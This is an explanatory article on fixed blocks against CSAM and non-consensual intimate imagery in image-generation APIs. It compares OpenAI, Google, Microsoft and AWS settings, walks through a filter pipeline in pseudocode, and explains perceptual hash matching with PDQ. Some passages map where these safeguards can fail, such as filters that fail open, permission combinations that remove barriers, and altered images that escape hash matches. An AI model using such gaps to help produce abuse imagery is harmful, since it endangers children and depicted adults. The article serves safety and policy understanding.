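# Fixed blocks on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery in image-generation APIs

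## What a fixed block is and which images it covers

Companies such as OpenAI and Google run image models on their own servers and sell access to businesses that build on them. Customers connect through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's software sends a written instruction, called a prompt, and sometimes a photograph to edit. The provider's system returns an image, or an error if a filter stops the request.

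A fixed block is a filter that the provider means to keep on regardless of a customer's settings, subscription, contract or approval. Customers can loosen many other filters, because a medical publisher and a children's game need different ones. Providers have strong reasons to want a fixed block for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which roughly means sexual images of real people who did not agree to them. Google forbids both for all users of its image models.

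### Who controls the filter

Each request involves three parties. The provider runs the model, the business customer (whom OpenAI calls a developer) builds a product on it, and the end user types the prompt into that product. The provider often knows the customer's account but nothing about the end user. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, therefore recommends that customers attach a stable code for each end user to their image requests, scrambled so that it reveals no name or email address. The code lets OpenAI trace abuse to one end user, which makes that person's conduct less likely to disrupt access for the whole business.

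OpenAI holds developers responsible for what their users do. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company notifies a developer whose users try to make or upload CSAM, gives the developer a chance to remove those users, and bans developers who let a pattern of such attempts continue.

An adjustable filter usually relies on a classifier, a model trained to sort content into categories. The classifier scores how likely a prompt or image is to be, for example, sexually explicit, and the customer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers its Gemini text models, lists such thresholds for four categories, with an option to turn them off, and none for CSAM. A fixed block may well use a score and a threshold too, but the provider sets them. "Fixed" therefore describes who controls the filter, not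 how much it catches. A fixed block also differs from a ban in a usage policy, which is a rule for customers that the provider still has to build software to enforce.

A fixed block depends on the provider running the model. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a service, which a third party manages, from a tool, which users run and configure on their own hardware. When someone downloads and runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to copy, no provider handles their requests or the resulting images.

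### The two categories

CSAM means sexual images or videos of people under 18. As Mai and colleagues point out, it is never consensual, and under some definitions it can be wholly synthetic, with no real child involved. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with a generative model. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, relay a distinction between fully synthetic material and material that starts from a real picture. Nudification, editing a photograph of a clothed person so that the person appears undressed, belongs to the second kind. OpenAI bans CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated", so its rule covers both kinds.

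Mai and colleagues define NCII as requiring a real, identifiable adult who did not consent to the making or sharing of the image. An edit that would turn an adult's photograph into NCII produces CSAM when the person in the photograph is 17. The term NCII is less settled than CSAM. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) uses NCII for both camera-made and synthetic images, and notes that researchers have no agreed definition and vary their terms to widen or narrow the scope.

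Both definitions have contested edges, and a provider has to settle each of them before any engineer can build a filter.

Sources differ on whether to include drawings. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) restricts its analysis to realistic and photorealistic images. Google treats cartoons and computer-generated images of child abuse as reportable. In 2024 it sent hundreds of thousands of such items from its platforms to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that receives companies' reports. The law on drawings varies by country, but a fixed block is the same for every customer, so the provider cannot simply defer to local law.

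Adults who look young are harder to classify. Mai and colleagues divide the two categories by the perceived age of the person shown, which is the only basis available for a wholly generated figure because it has no date of birth. In photographs of real people, some adults look like minors and some minors look like adults. A filter strict enough to stop everyone who might be 17 will therefore stop some 22-year-olds, and one loose enough to allow every 22-year-old will also allow some 17-year-olds.

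*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* separates CSAM from a broader class, child sexual exploitation material, which can include a family picture of a young child in a bikini. Nudity is thus a poor test for images of children, since an ordinary beach photograph may be innocent while an image of a clothed child in a sexual pose is not. For adults, coverage depends on how the provider words its rule. An edit that puts a real woman into underwear may count as "intimate" but not as "sexually explicit", in which case a rule limited to "sexually explicit" images would allow it.

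A block that covers only famous faces addresses a shrinking part of the problem. Providers are tempted to start with public figures because they are the easiest people to recognise, and fame does not amount to consent. But Mai and colleagues cite a study of nudification on the forum 4chan in which 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. For people who are not famous, the meaning of "identifiable" is vague. Mai and colleagues found no guidance on how closely a generated image must resemble a person, or on whether a tattoo or a birthmark is enough when the face is hidden.

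### Harm to real people

Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that synthetic images can harm real children in several ways, even when no one abused a child in front of a camera to make them. Some models were trained on datasets that contained abuse images. Offenders edit innocent photographs of children and generate new scenes with the likenesses of past victims, who may long since have reached safety. They also use fabricated pictures to extort money or real sexual images from minors. In the United States, 1 in 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 report having been victims of deepfake nudes, according to a survey by the child-protection organisation Thorn, cited by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) in *Position*.

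The case for blocking an image is different when it resembles no actual child. The clearest harm is then to investigations, because investigators spend time working out whether a realistic image shows a child in danger. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also argue that such material normalises abuse and can draw people into offending. The evidence for this is weaker. It comes largely from studies of people who already use CSAM, and they call the direct evidence linking harm-minimising beliefs to offending scant. They still put the burden of proof on those who call the material harmless, and the harm to investigations alone is reason enough for a provider to block it.

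Sexual deepfakes also harm the adults they depict, even when the images are obviously fake. In *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) list mental harm, damaged reputations, financial costs and withdrawal from online life. They also cite a survey in which respondents thought sexual deepfakes were no less wrong when labelled as fictional. A watermark or an "AI-generated" label therefore does little to reduce the harm to the person depicted.

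### Judging age and judging consent

A reviewer or classifier can estimate from an image whether it shows a sexualised minor, though the estimate will sometimes be wrong. Neither can tell from the image alone whether an adult consented to it. For example, a woman might commission a nude image of herself, and a former partner might generate an identical one without her consent. A classifier that receives only the image must give both the same score, so it will block both or pass both, however much training data it has.

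Ding and Suresh note that because any sexually explicit depiction of a minor is illegal under US federal law, authorities can collect confirmed images and companies can check new files against the collection. Nobody can build an equivalent collection for adults by looking at pictures, because the pictures don't show whether the people in them consented. *Understanding the Complexities of Responsibly Sharing NSFW Content Online* (2025), a study of Reddit, found signs of non-consent in the text around an image, such as a poster remarking that the woman did not know about the post or asking others to identify her. An API request contains little such text, and a user has no reason to volunteer it.

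An image doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so a provider that wants to stop NCII has to either block a visible category that overlaps with it, such as all sexual edits of uploaded photographs of people, or ask for separate proof of consent. A service that refuses all sexual images hardly needs to consider consent, because its broader rule already covers the abusive ones. Consent becomes a pressing question once the provider offers a permission tier for adult content, meaning a level of access with looser filters. Providers face no such choice with CSAM, because no permission could make it acceptable.

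### One request from start to finish

Suppose a company runs a photo-editing app on a provider's API. A user uploads a photograph and types an instruction, and the app sends both to the provider.

The provider first identifies the customer's account and looks up which settings its permission tier allows. A fixed block at this stage is a ban on customers or users the provider has already caught. OpenAI reports that some banned people return under new accounts, so the provider has to keep the ban up to date.

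OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes using a language model to check the prompt, which can lead to a refusal before the request reaches the image generator. OpenAI compares uploaded files with fingerprints of known CSAM and runs a classifier from Thorn to find CSAM that hasn't been catalogued. Since the same instruction can be harmless with one photograph and abusive with another, OpenAI also assesses the prompt and the picture together. Not every service checks at every point. Google's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a CSAM classifier that covers the images in a request but not the model's output.

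The next stage is generation, where the safeguard is in the model itself. Google notes that its model may refuse an unsafe prompt in text, separately from any filter. A developer can also try to keep the model from learning to draw such images at all by cleaning the training data, the only safeguard applied before any request arrives.

The output check is the last chance to block an image, and the only check that examines the generated image itself. Google uses separate error codes for blocked prompts and blocked images, so a customer can tell which check stopped a request.

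Logging and reporting come last. They cannot take back an image the user already has, but they can prevent the user from generating more. OpenAI says it reports all instances of CSAM to NCMEC, including uploads and requests, and bans the accounts behind them. A user can therefore be reported and banned even if the prompt was refused.

A provider can place a fixed block at any of these points, but if it uses only one, whatever that check misses gets through.

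### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a detector works. Recall is the share of prohibited items it catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that are actually prohibited.

If 100 of 10,000 requests are prohibited and a detector flags 150, including 90 of the prohibited ones, its recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and ten prohibited requests get through. Its precision is 90 out of 150, or 60%, because it also stopped 60 legitimate requests. If only 10 of the 10,000 were prohibited, the same detector would catch nine and still wrongly flag about 60, so precision would drop to roughly 13% while recall stayed at 90%. When abuse is rarer, a larger share of the flags are mistakes. A wrongly refused picture is a nuisance, but a wrong report to NCMEC can put an innocent person under suspicion, which is a reason to block on a weaker signal than the one that triggers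 a report.

Checking both the prompt and the image catches more violations than either check alone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images of all kinds, including violent and sexual ones. An automated grader judged that 685 of the resulting images broke the rules. The image check caught 598 of them (87.3%) and the prompt check 529 (77.2%). Together they caught 658, a recall of 96.1%, and missed 27. Recall alone does not measure how many forbidden images reach users. In the model's slower "thinking" mode, combined recall was lower, at 87.5%, but the share of attempts that ended in a missed violation was almost the same, 0.8% compared with 0.9%, because the model produced far fewer forbidden images.

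Both measures also require someone to know how each image should be classified. Trained reviewers can determine whether existing images are CSAM, although OpenAI notes that US law forbids a company to test its models with CSAM, even if it is simulated. For NCII, a reviewer who has only the picture can tell whether it is sexual and perhaps whom it shows, but would have to ask that person whether they consented.

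## Which settings customers can change and which blocks stay on

The main public evidence for which blocks are fixed is providers' customer documentation. Most of it covers the filters that customers can adjust, and it often gives the fixed ones only a sentence or two. The documentation shows what a company intends and commits to, but not how well the filters work, and outsiders have tested very little of that.

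### OpenAI's two moderation levels

OpenAI gives customers one control over image filtering, a parameter called `moderation` that they can set in each request. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, says the default value, `auto`, applies standard filtering that seeks to limit "certain categories of potentially age-inappropriate content". The other value, `low`, filters less. OpenAI's technical reference, *Create image*, lists no third value, so customers cannot turn filtering off. Neither document mentions an approval step for `low`, although OpenAI may ask an organisation to verify itself before it can use the image models.

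Customers can't adjust the filter by category, for example by relaxing it for nudity while keeping it strict for violence. The guide doesn't explain which categories `low` relaxes or by how much. OpenAI states that it filters all prompts and generated images under its content policy at either level. This is the closest the guide comes to describing a fixed block, and its explanation of moderation mentions neither CSAM nor NCII.

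Error messages also don't show whether a block is fixed or depends on the customer's settings. When OpenAI blocks a request, it may report the stage (input, output or, rarely, unknown) and a broad category such as "sexual" or "violence", but it withholds its internal labels and scores. A customer who gets "sexual" at the `low` setting can't tell whether the image exceeded that setting's looser threshold or hit a filter that no setting affects. But a more detailed error would also help an abuser adjust the next prompt.

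The strongest evidence of a fixed CSAM check at OpenAI comes from its data retention rules. OpenAI normally keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. With OpenAI's approval, customers can have their prompts and images excluded from those logs, for instance under Zero Data Retention. But OpenAI still scans every uploaded image and file for CSAM, and if the classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for manual review whatever the customer's arrangement. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* cites a legal duty to report apparent CSAM as the reason.

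This exception covers uploads and describes what OpenAI does with a flagged picture. It doesn't show how OpenAI handles generated images or whether a flagged request fails. The CSAM scan stays on even when an enterprise customer has approval, but the retention rules contain nothing comparable for NCII.

OpenAI also offers a Moderation API, which is separate from the `moderation` setting. Customers can use the API to check text and images in their own products. OpenAI warns that it is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection, and its category for sexual content involving minors works only on text. A photo-sharing app therefore couldn't rely on it to find CSAM in users' uploads.

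### Google's thresholds and its settings for people

Google gives customers finer control over Imagen, one of its image models. *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists three filtering thresholds but no "off" setting. The middle threshold is the default, and Google warns that the loosest, `block_only_high`, may increase objectionable content.

Google's Gemini text models have an "off" setting for the configurable filters, and it is the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. Unless a customer changes the settings, those filters don't block sexually explicit, hateful, harassing or dangerous responses. The filters for CSAM and personal information stay on because Google classes them as non-configurable.

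A second Imagen setting, `personGeneration`, controls who may appear in a picture. It can allow no people, adults only (including celebrities), or people of all ages. The default varies by model, and for Imagen 4 it is all ages. The setting is meant for ordinary pictures, such as a toy catalogue photograph of children playing, and none of its values allows sexual images of anyone.

For Veo, its video model, Google rejects requests to depict children unless the customer has selected the all-ages setting and Google has put the customer's project on an approval list, or allowlist. Google also uses an allowlist for photorealistic depictions of prominent people. Its published error codes for Gemini's image generation mention an allowlist for children but don't explain how a customer gets onto it.

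Google's error codes also distinguish the fixed block from the adjustable filters. The API returns `SAFETY` when a customer's own threshold stops a response from a Gemini text model, and `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` when the non-configurable filter stops it for prohibited content, which Google says usually means CSAM. A Google customer can therefore tell whether changing a setting could have made a difference, while an OpenAI customer can't.

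The evidence that these blocks are fixed is a little weaker for images than for text. Google uses the label "non-configurable" in its documentation for the text models. Its image and video services also have a "prohibited content" category, which Google links to "child safety or other sensitive content" for Veo. It is reasonable to infer that this category is fixed too, but the inference rests on the matching names and the lack of a setting to switch it off.

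### Microsoft's filters and who may turn them off

Microsoft sells OpenAI's image models through its Azure cloud and adds its own filters. The filters cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate content as safe, low, medium or high in severity. By default, they block medium- and high-severity content in both prompts and images.

According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, every customer can change these thresholds, but the loosest ordinary setting still blocks high-severity content. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter partly or fully off. Only "managed customers", broadly those with their own Microsoft account team, may apply. Microsoft was not admitting new customers to that group, and its documentation still had the same rules in December 2025.

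Microsoft handles CSAM differently from Google. It states that "All safety policies are configurable", and it places child sexual exploitation at the high level of the sexual category instead of giving it a separate filter. For ordinary customers this works like a fixed block, because even the loosest threshold stops high-severity content. Customers with approval to turn off the sexual filter lose this protection when they do so, and any remaining block on CSAM has to come from another part of the system.

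Microsoft's *Addressing AI and Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse Risks* describes multi-layered filters and policies meant to prevent its generative AI products from producing CSAM. When Microsoft brought an earlier OpenAI image model to Azure, *Unveiling GPT-image-1* presented Microsoft's content safety and abuse monitoring as additions to OpenAI's checks on inputs and outputs. An approved customer therefore probably still faces some CSAM block, but Microsoft's filter documentation, unlike Google's, doesn't identify a check that stays on after approval.

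Approval can change the monitoring as well as the filters. Microsoft's systems look for signs of abuse and may select samples of a customer's prompts and images for review, by humans where necessary. For customers approved for "modified abuse monitoring", Microsoft stops storing these prompts and images and ends human review. Automated review may continue, and Microsoft can restrict the account if it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse. Microsoft's description of this arrangement includes no exception for suspected CSAM, whereas OpenAI's comparable arrangement has an explicit one.

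Ordinary pictures of children need a separate permission. Microsoft blocks photorealistic images of minors by default but accepts requests for access, and it approves enterprise-tier customers automatically, regardless of what they plan to make. A customer allowed to depict minors and to turn off the sexual filter could remove both of the barriers that normally block abusive images on Azure. Prevention would then depend entirely on any remaining safeguards. Microsoft's documentation doesn't address whether one customer can hold both permissions.

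Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if Azure's filtering system is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering", and an error message in the response tells the customer so. This is called failing open. Microsoft's example is a text request, and it may handle images differently. Failing open is defensible for an adjustable filter, since a bank may prefer an unfiltered chatbot answer to no answer. It would be a serious flaw in a fixed block, because an outage would remove a protection that customers aren't allowed to turn off.

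### Blocks that a host adds to someone else's model

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs CSAM detection as part of Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers. AWS documents no customer setting for this detection. A June 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said that AWS would block any request if it detected apparent CSAM in the uploaded images. It listed hash matching and classifiers as examples of detection methods and said that no human reviewed customers' content.

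In a newer version of its text, AWS extends detection to generated images, a substantial improvement for a service that hosts image generators. But it also changes "will block" to "may block", so the current wording doesn't firmly promise that Bedrock stops every detected image. AWS may now also store a flagged image and review it, solely to determine whether it is CSAM. Some of these differences could be regional, since the newer text is for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud and AWS notes that features vary by region. In both versions, AWS "may" report to NCMEC or another authority.

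Google also hosts other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. It adds a CSAM classifier to all requests for the Claude models it hosts and describes this classifier as separate from the safety filters Anthropic ships with the models. The classifier checks only the images in a request, not the written prompt or the output.

The missing output check matters less for Claude than it would for an image generator, because Claude mostly answers in text. In an image generator, checking only uploads would leave a large gap, because nothing would examine the result when a user started from a written prompt or from an innocent family photograph that the classifier would rightly pass. A checklist entry of "CSAM filter: yes" can therefore describe very different levels of protection.

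The Claude classifier also shows that a fixed block can belong to the host instead of the model's developer. The same model may have different blocks depending on whether a customer buys it from its developer or through a cloud company. Hosts also report blocks differently. Bedrock returns an ordinary error for a blocked image, while Google's Claude service returns a status code that normally means success and reports the block in the message that follows, so a customer's software has to read that message to detect the block.

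### The settings compared

The table below shows what each company documents. The last column lists only content that a company names as the target of a block customers can't switch off, so it leaves out content that is banned only in a usage policy.

| Service | What customers can loosen | Whose approval they need | What stays on | Named in the fixed block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, images | `moderation`, from `auto` to `low`; no off setting | Nobody's for `low` | Filtering of all prompts and images; CSAM scan of uploads | CSAM |
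| Google, Gemini text | Four harm categories, down to off | Nobody's for off | Filters for CSAM and personal information | CSAM |
| Google, images and video | Three thresholds (Imagen); who may appear (Imagen and Veo) | Google's, to depict children or prominent people in Veo | Prohibited-content filter | Child safety, for Veo |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | Severity thresholds; filters off; photorealistic minors | Nobody's for thresholds; Microsoft's for the other two, automatic at enterprise tier for minors | No filter described as permanent; automated abuse review may continue | Neither |
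| AWS, Bedrock | No documented setting for CSAM detection | Not applicable | CSAM detection on image inputs and outputs | CSAM |
| Claude hosted by Google | No documented setting for the CSAM classifier | Not applicable | CSAM check on images in requests | CSAM |

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do not document an adult tier for images, meaning a named access level that permits sexual content. OpenAI's `low` setting does not grant permission to generate such content. Google's usage policy for Gemini images forbids sexually explicit content whatever thresholds the customer sets. Microsoft comes closest because approved customers can turn off the sexual filter, but they must still follow Microsoft's code of conduct. xAI, by contrast, introduced an adult mode for its Grok model, and a later section examines its failures.

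### How a fixed block runs apart from the customer's threshold

The companies don't publish their filter code. The logic below is a simplified version of what a fixed block requires, and Google's separate error codes are consistent with that logic.

```
handle(request, customer):

    result = fixed_check(request)        # reads no customer setting
    if result is FLAGGED: hold_for_review(request)
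    if result is not CLEAR: return BLOCKED

    limit = chosen_threshold(customer)   # a number, or OFF with approval
    if limit is not OFF and sexual_score(request) >= limit:
        return FILTERED

    image = generate(request)

    result = fixed_check(request, image)
    if result is FLAGGED: hold_for_review(request, image)
    if result is not CLEAR: return BLOCKED

    if limit is not OFF and sexual_score(image) >= limit:
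        return FILTERED

    return image
```

The function `fixed_check` receives the request and later the image, but never the customer's record, so no setting, contract or approval can change its result. The customer's threshold is used only to set `limit`, which applies only to the sexual-content score.

An engineer could easily make the mistake of putting the fixed check inside the condition "if limit is not OFF". The system would then behave correctly for every ordinary customer, but it would not apply the CSAM block to customers approved to turn the filter off. On a literal reading, Microsoft's sexual category has this structure, because child exploitation is the top level of a filter that customers can remove with approval.

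The condition "is not CLEAR" also handles outages. If the fixed check crashes or times out, it never returns CLEAR, so the request stops. The provider loses some legitimate business during an outage but doesn't serve unchecked images.

### Two requests at three tiers

Suppose the sexual-content score runs from 0 to 1. The adjustable filter blocks anything that scores 0.4 or more at the default tier and 0.8 or more at the loosened tier, and it is off at the approved-enterprise tier. These numbers are invented for the example.

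Suppose a health charity wants an illustration of a fictional adult for a leaflet on breast self-examination. The picture scores 0.5, and the filter wrongly blocks it at the default tier, so the charity has a good reason to ask for looser settings. At the loosened tier the picture is allowed because its score is below 0.8, and at the approved tier the score isn't used. The picture passes the fixed check at every tier.

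Now suppose someone uses the charity's tool to ask for CSAM. If the fixed check recognises the request, the provider refuses before generating anything and holds the material for review. This happens at all three tiers, regardless of the charity's settings or its legitimate purpose.

Removing the default sexual-content filter for approved customers weakens protection against CSAM even though the fixed CSAM block stays on, because the filter catches some requests that the block misses. Suppose the block catches 95 of 100 requests for CSAM, and the filter would catch four of the other five. One abusive image then gets through at the default tier and five at the approved tier. A provider can therefore keep its promise that no customer may disable the CSAM block and still have weaker protection for its most trusted customers. It can fix this by making the block stricter when the adjustable filter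 is loose, or by adding a second independent check.

"Approved enterprise" also means different things at different companies. OpenAI's documented approval affects what the company stores, and approved customers still have only two values for the `moderation` setting. Microsoft's approval can let a customer turn off a filter entirely. Anyone comparing the two companies' safety would need to check which kind of approval each offers.

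### CSAM by name and NCII by policy

With one large exception, the documents suggest that providers tend to name CSAM as the target of a technical block that stays on, but more often forbid NCII in a policy and rely on general sexual-content filters to enforce that policy.

Google's usage policy forbids both CSAM and NCII, but its list of filter codes for Gemini images has entries for children, celebrities, sexual content and prohibited content, and none for NCII. The "prohibited content" category might include some NCII, since Google's description for Veo includes "other sensitive content", but customers have no way to know whether it does. AWS mentions CSAM but not NCII in its account of abuse detection, and OpenAI's exception to its retention rules covers only CSAM.

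Unlike the other providers, Microsoft places CSAM at the severe end of an adjustable category in its filter documentation. Its approach to NCII matches theirs. *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* sets out a Microsoft policy that applies equally to real and synthetic images, while the company's image filter measures how explicit a picture is. The filter's high severity level includes voyeurism and sexual violence, but these labels describe only what an image appears to show, so they don't establish whether the person in it consented.

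If an API relies on its general sexual filter to block NCII, every customer who loosens that filter for a good reason also loosens the protection for people in photographs. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of an adult colleague and asks for a sexual version that would score 0.7. The default threshold of 0.4 blocks the request, but the loosened threshold of 0.8 and the approved tier both allow it. Without a separate check for NCII, the API treats this abusive request the same way as the health charity's public-service illustration.

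Some providers partly close this gap with identity filters. Google can block photorealistic images of celebrities, and Microsoft by default checks prompts to image models for public figures. For the older model GPT-image-1, OpenAI had measures intended to block realistic pictures of people on a blocklist, according to Microsoft's *gpt-image-1*. None of these filters would protect the colleague in the photograph, who is neither famous nor on a blocklist.

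### What outsiders have checked

There is little independent evidence about these settings, and it is mostly anecdotal. In KINTO Technologies' *Tips for safe AI image editing* (2025), a developer reports that GPT-image-1 on Azure refused to edit images of minors, including people whose age it apparently judged from context. This matches Microsoft's documented default. The block went well beyond CSAM, since it stopped edits whether or not they involved sexual content.

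The same test can't show whether Microsoft or OpenAI blocked the request. Microsoft restricts photorealistic minors by default, and OpenAI had built its own measures against uploads with photorealistic minors into that model. A refusal from either would look much the same to the developer, so the test doesn't show what would happen if Microsoft lifted its restriction.

In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes asking the newer model GPT-image-2 for six images with `moderation` set to `low` and receiving none. According to the error message, the block occurred at the output stage, in the category "sexual". The developer considered this an over-refusal and reported that ChatGPT accepted comparable requests. One complaint can't establish how often this happens, but it confirms that `low` still filters some sexual output. It also suggests that OpenAI's own app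 and its API may filter differently.

Both reports concern requests that the developers considered legitimate, and neither tested a block on CSAM or NCII. The documentation is least clear about whether a CSAM block remains when an Azure customer has the sexual filter off. Only such a customer could observe this, and US law is an obstacle to testing it.

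## Matching uploads against lists of known images

Hash matching compares an uploaded image with a list of images that people have already identified as abusive. Facebook and other companies adopted it for services where people share files, because the same abuse images keep reappearing there. OpenAI also uses it to find known CSAM in uploads to its models. Image generators pose a harder problem because they can produce new images, which are not on any list.

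The method relies on short fingerprints called perceptual hashes. Davis and Rosen (2019) write in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* that a company can use these hashes to tell whether two files are the same or similar without having the original. Keeping a copy of an abuse image would be illegal in the United States, and hashes let a company look for the image without one.

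### From a picture to 256 bits

Cryptographic hashes, such as MD5, identify only exact copies of a file. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), an Australian police evaluation, notes that files often change slightly as people share them, for instance when a service converts them to another format. Any such change produces a completely different cryptographic hash. A perceptual hash depends on how the picture looks, so it stays nearly the same.

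PDQ is the easiest perceptual hash to examine because Facebook (now Meta) published its code in 2019. PDQ shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels, discards the colour, then smooths the picture and reduces it to a 64-by-64 grid of brightness values. A calculation called the discrete cosine transform rewrites this grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that carry the detail. PDQ keeps a 16-by-16 block of the broad patterns, which gives 256 numbers. Each number above the median becomes a 1, and the rest become 0s.

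PDQ produces a 256-bit hash. Resizing and compression mostly affect fine detail, which PDQ discards. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score, because an almost uniform picture, such as a clear sky, has too few features for a useful hash.

A computer compares two hashes by counting the bits that differ, a number called the Hamming distance. Identical hashes have a distance of 0, and hashes of unrelated pictures differ on average in about half their bits, or 128. PDQ's documentation recommends treating two pictures as a match if their distance is 31 or less.

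### A comparison by hand

A toy version with 16 bits is small enough to work through on paper. It skips the wave patterns and compares brightness directly with the median. Suppose a listed image shrinks to the grid on the left, and someone uploads a copy that another program has compressed and saved again:

```
Listed image           Resaved copy

210  190   60   50     208  188   62   51
180  130   40   30     179  118   42   31
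110   80  150  160     122   82  149  158
 70   20  140  200      71   22  139  199
```

The median is 120 in both grids. Read row by row, the listed image's hash is 1100 1100 0011 0011. In the copy, one square has dropped from 130 to 118 and another has risen from 110 to 122, so both have crossed the median. The copy's hash is therefore 1100 1000 1011 0011, which differs from the listed image's hash in two places.

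PDQ's threshold allows about 12% of the bits to differ, or roughly two out of 16. The table compares the listed image with four uploads, using that threshold and a looser one.

| Upload | Hash | Distance | Match at 2 or less | Match at 4 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resaved copy | 1100 1000 1011 0011 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Heavily altered copy | 1100 0110 0011 0101 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Innocent picture with a similar layout | 1010 1100 0011 0101 | 4 | No | Yes |
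| Unrelated picture | 1010 0110 1001 0101 | 8 | No | No |

The looser threshold catches the altered copy but also flags the innocent picture. No threshold can separate them, because both are at a distance of 4.

### Setting the threshold

Dalins and colleagues used a threshold of 30 instead of 31, which makes little difference. The median splits the 256 numbers of a good-quality picture into equal halves, so its hash has as many 1s as 0s. Two such hashes always differ in an even number of places, so their distance is never exactly 31.

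If each bit were an independent coin toss, the chance of two unrelated pictures coming within 31 bits of each other would be less than 1 in 10^36. At a threshold of 60, it would still be about 1 in 400 quadrillion. Under that assumption, a company could loosen the threshold considerably and still expect no false matches.

The bits in real pictures' hashes aren't as random as coin tosses, because many pictures have the same composition. Passport photographs, for example, all show a head and shoulders against a plain background. Dalins and colleagues found that some bits were more often 1 or more often 0 within a single collection, particularly in the abuse images, and that these biases were weaker when they combined several collections. False matches are therefore most likely between pictures of the same kind, and a company has to measure the false-match rate on real images. *Hamming Distributions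 of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) does this for PDQ and several other algorithms, with 250,000 comparisons for each combination of algorithm and alteration.

The Australian evaluation measured how often PDQ recognises an altered copy, using 225,887 images that police had reviewed and classified as child exploitation material in ten investigations. After a change of file format, 99.96% of the images still matched their originals, and about 95% had exactly the same hash. PDQ also did very well on copies that were only moderately smaller. It did much worse when the visible content changed, and the researchers regard some of those changes as attempts to avoid detection. They estimated that catching more of these copies would require extra hashes for each image and a threshold of nearly 60, which would also produce more false matches.

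Listed images make up a tiny share of uploads, so even a low rate of false matches can mean that many of the matches are wrong. A person should therefore look at the image before the provider reports anyone. A later section covers a real example, Amazon's false matches in its training data.

A company can estimate how often a list matches its own traffic before committing to use the list. Facebook's *Goals and non-goals*, a design document for a free matching program, proposes a trial on about 4.6 million images sampled over a week. If one image in a million is on the list, a sample of that size has a 99% chance of including at least one match.

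Cost is a weak reason not to check uploads against a list of known images. A PDQ hash takes up 32 bytes, so a list of ten million needs about 320 megabytes. Facebook's design goal was to search a list of that size on a single machine for less than ten US cents per thousand images. In the Australian tests, an ordinary laptop from 2019 hashed most images in under a tenth of a second, which suggests that hashing takes little computing power.

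### PhotoDNA and Safer

Microsoft's PhotoDNA, like PDQ, measures how similar images are. It is older than PDQ, and Microsoft has released much less detail about it. Microsoft has offered it for use against child abuse since about 2009. Dalins and colleagues report that PhotoDNA is free, but that users must sign a licence before they receive the code and that Microsoft largely limits its use to organisations that deal directly with child exploitation material. Eligible companies can also get a sublicence through the Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety.

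Thorn's commercial product Safer has a matching component, Safer Match, that combines several hashing methods with a database of verified CSAM hashes, according to Thorn (2025). Thorn sells it to AI companies partly for cleaning training data. The next section covers a classifier in the same product family that detects abuse images not on any list.

A company that uses several hashing methods can check uploads against more lists. A PDQ hash can only be compared with other PDQ hashes, so a list of PhotoDNA hashes is useless to a company that runs only PDQ. A company needs both a hashing method and a list of hashes made with it, and OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* warns developers that not every supplier provides both.

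Because PDQ is open, companies that can't get a licence for a closed system can use it, and outsiders can test the algorithm. People who want to avoid detection can also study it. Davis and Rosen present PDQ as an additional layer for companies that already use other matching technology, which is a sensible use.

### Who compiles the lists

NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove CSAM from the internet, supply hashes to companies. NCMEC offers lists of known CSAM, of other exploitative content and of CSAM made with generative AI. The IWF also offers Image Intercept, a matching service for small businesses and startups that lack the expertise to build their own.

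Before an image can go on a list of confirmed CSAM, someone has to find it and establish what it shows. An organisation then computes the image's hash and distributes the hash. Companies can add images from their own services. OpenAI, for example, matches uploads against known CSAM flagged by its child safety team and against Thorn's vetted library.

Hash matching's main strength is that it relies on human judgement. ROOST's *Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA)*, a guide to open-source moderation software, describes a match with a verified list such as NCMEC's as a strong signal, unlike a classifier's output. A classifier estimates what a picture shows, whereas a correct match means a reviewer has already classified almost the same picture.

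The reliability of a match depends on the quality of the list. If a reviewer lists an innocent picture by mistake, every copy of it will match, however strict the threshold. A service therefore has to be able to withdraw an entry quickly. Under Facebook's design goals, a disabled hash should stop matching within ten minutes. The goals allow up to a day for fetching new entries from outside organisations, so even a well-run service won't recognise a newly listed image immediately.

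NCMEC's list of AI-generated CSAM extends matching to synthetic images, but only those that someone has already found and reviewed. If an offender posts a generated image and NCMEC lists it, other services can use the list to recognise copies, but not to detect new images the offender generates.

### Lists that victims build themselves

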